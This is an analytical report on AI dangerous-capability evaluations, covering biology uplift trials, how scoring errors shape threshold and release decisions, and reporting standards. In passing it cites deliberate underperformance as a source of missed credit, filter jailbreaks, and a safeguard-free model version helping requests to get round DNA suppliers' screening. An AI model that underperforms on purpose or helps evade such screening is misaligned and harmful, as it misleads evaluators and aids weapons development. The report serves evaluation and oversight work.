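*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with many of the same models but involved no laboratory work. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from six sets, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who could program, each did longer coding and design tasks either with models or without them.

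Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, above the experts' 22.2 per cent. This comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30.

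The apparent uplift depends heavily on the all-or-nothing scoring of these questions. If each question had six statements and errors were independent, novices would have judged about 61 per cent of statements correctly without models and 81 per cent with them. The uplift ratio is 5.4 for whole questions but 1.3 for statements, or 2.8 for statements after the correction for guessing. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it allows comparisons between studies that use different measures, but here the same answers could produce three different ratios.

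The direction of the effect was more stable. Zhang and colleagues also scored the answers by how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. Novices with models did better by this measure too, on all three sets of multiple-response questions and at every checkpoint.

The one test on which models didn't help was a long virology design task graded with a rubric. People with models scored 53.4 per cent and people without scored 58.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't show that rubrics hide uplift, because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left the models less to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and had to drop three of the ten grading criteria for one of the six parts.

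### Why the questions and the laboratory disagree

Hong and colleagues had chosen their models for high scores on biology questions. One of the models, o3, had outscored most expert virologists. Many people expected such models to make a large difference in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts were a success rate of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent.

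The forecasters were also too optimistic about the group without models, so part of their error was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners. But their two forecasts differed by 15 percentage points, well above the largest gain compatible with the trial, which was about 7 points. The trial's small size can't fully explain the disagreement, and neither can lucky guessing, which rarely succeeds on multiple-response questions.

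Hands-on skill is a more popular explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach laboratory technique better than text. But the pattern across tasks fits this explanation poorly. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without a model, and models seemed to help most with that task. In cloning, much of the trouble arose before the lab work began, because the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials. AISI saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design plasmids. High scores on troubleshooting questions apparently didn't mean that the models could do this part of the job.

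Novices may also have used the models less well than they could have. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of sick cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. In the computer-based study, models working alone scored 49.2 per cent on the molecular biology questions, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. Most of these novices tried to verify the models' output, and some may have rejected correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models outscored the best model alone, by 27.8 per cent to 21.1 per cent.

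If poor use of the models were the main problem, people who used them more should have done better in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this for cell culture, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, warns in a commentary for METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what a model could do in the real world. He argues that people are slow to learn how to use a model and that outside developers may need months to build tools around it.

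The two studies probably show that the models' question scores reflected real ability but the questions covered too little of the job, and that novices used only part of the help the models could offer. A practised user might have got more help with cell culture, but practice alone wouldn't have fixed the models' mistakes in cloning.

### Written plans and critical errors

In some trials, participants write plans without doing laboratory work, and experts check the plans for errors. Anthropic ran two such trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2* of an online summary of the company's system card, protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol.

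All three models score zero if only complete protocols count, but plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, about a third fewer than the 6.6 with Opus 4.6. If these errors occurred independently and at the same average rate in every plan, the chance of a plan having none would be e⁻⁶·⁶, or 0.14 per cent, with Opus 4.6 and e⁻⁴·³, or 1.4 per cent, with Mythos Preview. Despite this tenfold increase, a trial with a few dozen plans would probably find none free of critical errors with either model. If the average fell to one critical error per plan, 37 per cent of plans would have none.

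These chances are rough because real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why an error count can give earlier warning than a pass rate. Like other partial scores, an error count can also mislead if the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, which suggests that a difference of one failure per plan could be noise.

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test also rose, from 48.3 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 57.4 per cent for Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only these scores would have noticed the improvement but couldn't have known that each plan still contained several critical errors.

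In the trial on catastrophic scenarios, the graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Both criteria matter because a sound plan is not evidence of uplift if the model contributed little to it, and a plan that the model much improved may still fail.

### From trial results to real-world risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers on AI and biosecurity, focusing on how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Epoch AI studied the biology tests of eight AI companies and found that even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills almost always miss many real-world complications. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio, which makes such tests, calls the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

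A laboratory trial covers more of that distance, but not all of it. Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one project. They could attempt virus production with plasmids from the researchers even if their own cloning had failed. This made the work easier than it would be for a novice starting from nothing. On the other hand, participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. A determined group could take longer and might include somebody with training. The trial provides little evidence about how much models help experts, and METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run.

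Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out during this trial, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. The study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. By comparison, METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, and evaluators can give that test to every new model.

After learning the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 per cent of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. Those forecasts could easily be too low. Models may have had particular trouble with DNA sequences in 2025, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors with them. Fixing that weakness could raise the completion rate sharply, because cloning was one of the two core tasks that stopped most people.

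METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean, and relying on benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and fit an equation that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, and use new trials as spot checks. Fitting the equation would require many more trials than exist, and it could fail when a new model overcomes a weakness that the benchmarks don't measure. Until somebody repeats the laboratory trial with current models, its null result is poor evidence that those models give novices little help.

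## How scores enter threshold and release decisions

The laboratory trial could rule out very large uplift but not moderate uplift. The conclusions that a cheaper test's score can support depend on the test's error rates.

When a developer rules a capability out because of a low score, the error to worry about is missed credit. In the bias formula, the score S is always at least c(1 − m), so

c ≤ S/(1 − m)

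The false-credit rate doesn't affect this upper limit, so it holds however many clues the answer options gave away. If a model scores 20 per cent on a quiz where m is at most 0.05, its true ability is at most 21 per cent. With the same score on hacking exercises where m could be as high as 0.40, its true ability could be as high as 33 per cent. If m is unknown, it could be anything up to 100 per cent.

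Ruling a capability in depends on the other error rate. A model loses the point on at least (1 − c)(1 − f) of the items, which gives

c ≥ (S − f)/(1 − f)

This is the classical correction for guessing, used here as a lower limit. A model that scores 30 per cent on exercises where f is at most 0.02 has the skill for at least 29 per cent of them, even if it failed some because it looked in the wrong folder. On a four-option quiz, where f is 0.25, the same score gives a lower limit of only 7 per cent.

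A test that overstates ability can therefore still rule a capability out if the score is low enough, and a test that understates it can still rule one in if the score is high enough. Both limits need an extra margin for chance. The term m covers everything that makes a capable model fail, including refusals, poor tools and deliberate underperformance. Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests never give an upper limit on ability, which amounts to claiming that nobody can put a ceiling on m. That may be too pessimistic for a model that has good tools, many attempts and its safeguards removed, but the developer has to argue for the ceiling.

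The limits also apply only to the skill tested. A low score is reassuring if the harm requires that skill, but a model with a high score may still lack something else the harm requires. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) likewise consider poor results on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk, and good results "highly ambiguous".

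### A decision that flips with the scoring rule

Suppose a company has a model that might help people break into small firms' websites. If the company releases it without safeguards, the expected damage is £50 million × c, where c is the model's true ability, meaning the share of a set of hacking exercises that it has the skill to solve. Assume that safeguards cost £20 million and prevent all the damage. They are worth buying if 50c is more than 20, which means c is above 40 per cent.

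The model captures the flag in 30 of 100 exercises. Because 30 is below the threshold of 40, the company releases the model without safeguards. But these exercises have the same error rates as the invented example earlier (f = 0.02, m = 0.40), so the best estimate of the model's ability is 0.28/0.58, or 48 per cent. The company has saved £20 million but accepted about £24 million of expected damage.

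If the company instead gave credit for any success in five independent attempts (f = 0.10 and m = 0.01, as before), the same model would score about 53 per cent, and the company would buy the safeguards. This rule can also lead the company to overspend. A weaker model with a true ability of 35 per cent would score about 41 per cent, and the company would spend £20 million to prevent £17.5 million of damage.

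Either scoring rule would work if the company set the cut-off at about 25 per cent for one attempt or 45 per cent for five.

Even if the company knows both error rates exactly, chance makes the estimate of 48 per cent uncertain. With 100 exercises, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 33 to 64 per cent. If the company trusts only the ceiling on m, it can conclude only that the ability is at most 50 per cent, and if it trusts only the ceiling on f, that the ability is at least 29 per cent. The cut-off lies between those two figures, so neither limit shows whether the ability is above or below it. The company therefore needs better estimates of the error rates, an expert's opinion or a policy of caution.

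### Counting the tests above a threshold

The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) are an unusually clear example of how scores can feed into a decision. The company's High threshold concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. OpenAI ran four tests for this threshold and compared each result with an "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores.

| Test | What earns the point | Threshold | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |
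|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Every statement judged correctly | 31% | Both above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | A correct short answer | 54% | Both below (best 44.1%) |
| Tacit knowledge | One of four options, with refusals counted as right | 80% | Both above (best 83.0%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | A correct short answer | 36.4% | Both above |

OpenAI treated both models as High, with three of the four results above the thresholds. One of those three, the tacit-knowledge result, depends on how refusals and partial answers are scored. OpenAI reports the original scores and a version that counts all such replies as successes, and it uses the adjusted version to say that both models crossed 80 per cent. The adjustment gives the models credit for questions they could have answered fully, but also for some they could not. This makes the test better for ruling out a dangerous capability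 and worse for showing that a model has one. If the original scores were below 80 per cent, only two of the four results would have been above the thresholds without the adjustment. The classification would probably have been the same, because OpenAI already treated the earlier GPT-5.6 models as High.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can help experts develop new threats or do the whole job without people. OpenAI had three biological design tests for this threshold and ran two. Both results were below the tests' thresholds, which OpenAI had set with the help of a survey of 20 experts. OpenAI decides by majority, so it skipped the third test, which couldn't have changed the outcome.

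Deciding by majority makes it easier to rule a capability out than acting on any single test that crosses its threshold. Suppose each of three tests has a 30 per cent chance of staying below its threshold when the model has the capability, and a 10 per cent chance of crossing it when the model doesn't. If the tests are independent, a majority rule misses 22 per cent of capable models and raises a false alarm for 3 per cent of the others. Acting on any single crossing reduces misses to 3 per cent but increases false alarms to 27 per cent. Real tests of one model probably err together, so the rules would differ less than this. Still, for a capability called Critical, a miss presumably does far more harm than a false alarm.

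OpenAI also describes its results in two incompatible ways. It tests models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities", but later writes that the evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". The second description is more accurate, and it supports the conclusion that the models reach High but weakens the conclusion that they are below Critical.

One set of OpenAI's hacking tests uses a scoring rule that is better suited to ruling out a capability than to showing that a model has it reliably. A model passes a simulated network attack if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds a tenth of the time would pass 81 per cent of the time, so a pass shows little about reliability. Sixteen failures are more informative, because a model with a success rate above 17 per cent would fail every attempt less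 than one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios. OpenAI placed it below Critical because its measured abilities resembled those of the July version, which was also below Critical. OpenAI didn't run its tests of AI self-improvement, for a similar reason.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a newer model. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI then classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach this level, but still released it (OpenAI, 2026). A model that crosses even the highest threshold can therefore still be released, depending on the safeguards.

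### GPT-6.2 Astra, with and without safeguards

The November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes several new exploratory biology tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. In one, the model estimates the chance that each of 21 unpublished experiments supported its hypothesis. Another gives separate scores for the accuracy and novelty of a model's new computational method. A third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold for this third test yet, so readers can't tell what any score on it would have meant for the decision.

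OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They reported "weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI had told them to use minimal prompts, like an adversary without specialist knowledge, so their finding is better evidence about what such a person would get than about what a skilled user could.

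Outside testers also had versions without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of one underlying model that differ only in their protections. Some had the full production safeguards, some had the separate biology filters switched off, and a "railfree" version had neither the filters nor the model's own trained safeguards. One agentic test involves requests for help getting round the checks that DNA suppliers run. The railfree version scored 69.8 per cent, while the production versions refused every request. If SecureBio had tested only the production versions and scored refusals as failures, the model would have scored zero.

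That zero would be useless for ruling out the capability because, as SecureBio notes, people can get past filters with jailbreaks, and developers switch them off for trusted customers. The comparison also uncovered a fault that no capability score would have revealed, which was the most consequential finding of the assessment. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests, though earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and the next version refused 100 per cent.

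On the Virology Capabilities Test, the early version with the filters off scored about 61 per cent, while experts scored 21.6 per cent. It scored about the same on an updated test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. If the two tests are equally difficult, shortcuts explain little of its lead over experts. SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores, but all four versions scored between 59 and 62 per cent, so leaving them out probably made little difference.

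### When the scores are high and experts decide

Automated scores matter less in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts' score of 0.221 counts as notable. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark. It scored low on a third test, but Anthropic warns that the test's automatic grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't work. There is no estimate of either kind of error, so the score can't support any conclusion, and Anthropic plans to drop the test.

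Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model crosses CB-1. The scores made this a serious possibility, so Anthropic treats the model as if it does, as a precaution.

For the higher threshold, CB-2, expert judgement outweighed the scores. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. Mythos 5.1 did well on both automated tests, and on one of them, designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 human participants. But the biology experts who worked with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means comparable to a world-leading expert, and none of them gave it a 4. They found that it rarely had new ideas, and that it made over-optimistic plans and produced errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Anthropic concluded that the model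 doesn't cross CB-2.

These judgements of how the model works cover weaknesses that an automated score would miss, but they can also understate its ability. Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most out of a model is still "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers, and that these weaknesses may have been more severe in the version the experts used. One chemistry expert scored the model's help at 0, while two others found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. This gap suggests that the result depends a good deal on the user. In an outside review, MCNAIR also points out how much the decision relies on human-intensive evaluations. When Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for the earlier Mythos 5 in June, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

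The pattern continued in November with Mythos 5.2. Teams used the model in a 16-hour exercise, and graders rated none of their plans above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't cross CB-2 but asks what number would have. The question is reasonable, since a rise from 8.4 days to 15 didn't cross it and, without a stated figure, neither would a rise to 20 or 40.

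Anthropic does set a numerical threshold for AI research, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress due to AI. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate of a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3, and disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold. The estimate is too uncertain and too close to the threshold to show whether the model has reached it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already rated this risk as low with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete task-based tests "have saturated". Models now get nearly everything right on those tests, so the results can no longer rule the capability out.

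Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on threshold decisions that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to the summary in *Section 2*. The change reflects how these decisions already work, but it makes them harder for outsiders to check.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical capability level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The company's framework, updated in April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that reaching one triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the risk becomes critical. An alert based on a score that overstates a model's capability does little harm if it leads only to further assessment.

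### Have the companies answered their critics?

In mid-2025, critics argued that companies' published results often didn't support their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but the company rated it below its High capability threshold without explaining which results would have led to a High rating. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous weapons, with no human scores for comparison. Critics also thought that weak elicitation hid some of what models could do. The score on Google DeepMind's one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

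Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, had similar concerns about biology. Benchmarks with automatic grading made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public benchmarks were close to saturation. The companies described the rest so briefly that outsiders couldn't tell what they measured. In one trial, for instance, Anthropic set its level of concern at five times a baseline of 25 per cent, or 125 per cent, which is possible only if the scale went past 100.

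Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The tests didn't settle whether the model could help amateurs build weapons, but they made it plausible enough to justify precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could no longer rule this out.

The 2026 documents partly resolve this. OpenAI now gives a threshold for each established biology test, explains where it came from and applies a rule for combining the results. It doesn't explain how passing three of the four tests translates into more novices succeeding. Anthropic publishes the scale its experts use and lists the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, but not the rating that would put a model above it. Although elicitation has also improved, with maximum reasoning effort, model versions without safeguards and, on some tests, many attempts, high scores are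 still ambiguous.

### What better reporting would cost

The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 experts, covers much of what the critics found missing. Under the standard, developers should state which results would rule a capability in or out, how they score each answer, which safeguards were active during testing, and how the model's results compare with people's. They should also state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, whether they registered this in advance, and how long they had to interpret the results before release.

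Most of this reporting takes little effort, because the developer already has the information and the template is three pages long. Human baselines are the main exception, since they require recruiting experts. Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those to an independent body that confirms them in the published document. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet every criterion with a test whose errors all push the score in the wrong direction, and the summary checklist has no item on whether anyone read the transcripts.

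SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November. The model was released four days later, which left enough time to read the report but not to repeat a doubtful test.

Reading transcripts takes longer than scoring only the final answer. At 50 minutes each, roughly the speed that DeepRed's graders reached with practice, 500 runs would take one person more than ten weeks. If a model screened the runs first and passed on a tenth of them, the reading would take about a week, but the evaluators would miss whatever the screening model missed. They could estimate how much that was by checking a random sample of the runs it rejected.

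Reporting scores with and without disputed runs takes very little extra work once someone has labelled the runs, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how informative this can be. Evaluators can also use the scores to decide where further work is worthwhile. If the model is below the cut-off even when every disputed run counts as a success, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. If the decision depends on how the disputed runs are counted, evaluators need to repeat them, which may take days for a hacking exercise and much longer for a trial with people.

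Fixing thresholds before testing prevents anyone from choosing them after seeing the score. When Anthropic found new measures for its RNA test that separated recent models better, it reported them but kept applying the preset thresholds to the original measures. Setting thresholds in advance needn't delay a release, because developers can do it while the model is still in training, but it does take expert time. OpenAI used 12 experts to set the threshold for one troubleshooting test and 19 for another.

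A threshold fixed in advance can still become outdated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates the thresholds for AI research and new weapons. These changes may well be improvements, but readers can judge them only if Anthropic also reports how its current models would have done under the old wording. A preset cutoff also has little effect if crossing it leads only to more discussion, as happened with the automated tests for CB-2.

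### Cheap tests as a first screen

Answer-only tests are still useful. A multiple-choice test costs little to run, gives a result the same day and lets evaluators compare every new model with every old one. It can clear weak models if its missed-credit rate is low and the harm requires the knowledge it tests. Evaluators should remove refusals, use good tools and allow several attempts. They can tolerate a fair amount of false credit, since it mainly leads them to examine some harmless models more closely.

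Using a quick test to decide which models need a full expert review can save a lot of money. Suppose a company has 20 model versions to check, and the quick test costs £5,000 per version and a full review £500,000. Reviewing every version would cost £10 million, but if the quick test clears 15 of them, the total falls to £2.6 million. The company is better off if the expected harm from wrongly cleared versions is less than the £7.4 million it saves. If each cleared version has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, a miss would have to cost less than about £49 million. A miss on a catastrophic capability could cost far more, so the quick test would have to be much more reliable or clear only models that are plainly weak.

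Companies already limit testing in similar ways. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that aren't among the most capable, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. For its strongest models, a screen based on today's biology questions wouldn't reduce the number of full reviews, because these models score more than twice as high as experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and would all pass through the screen to the full review.
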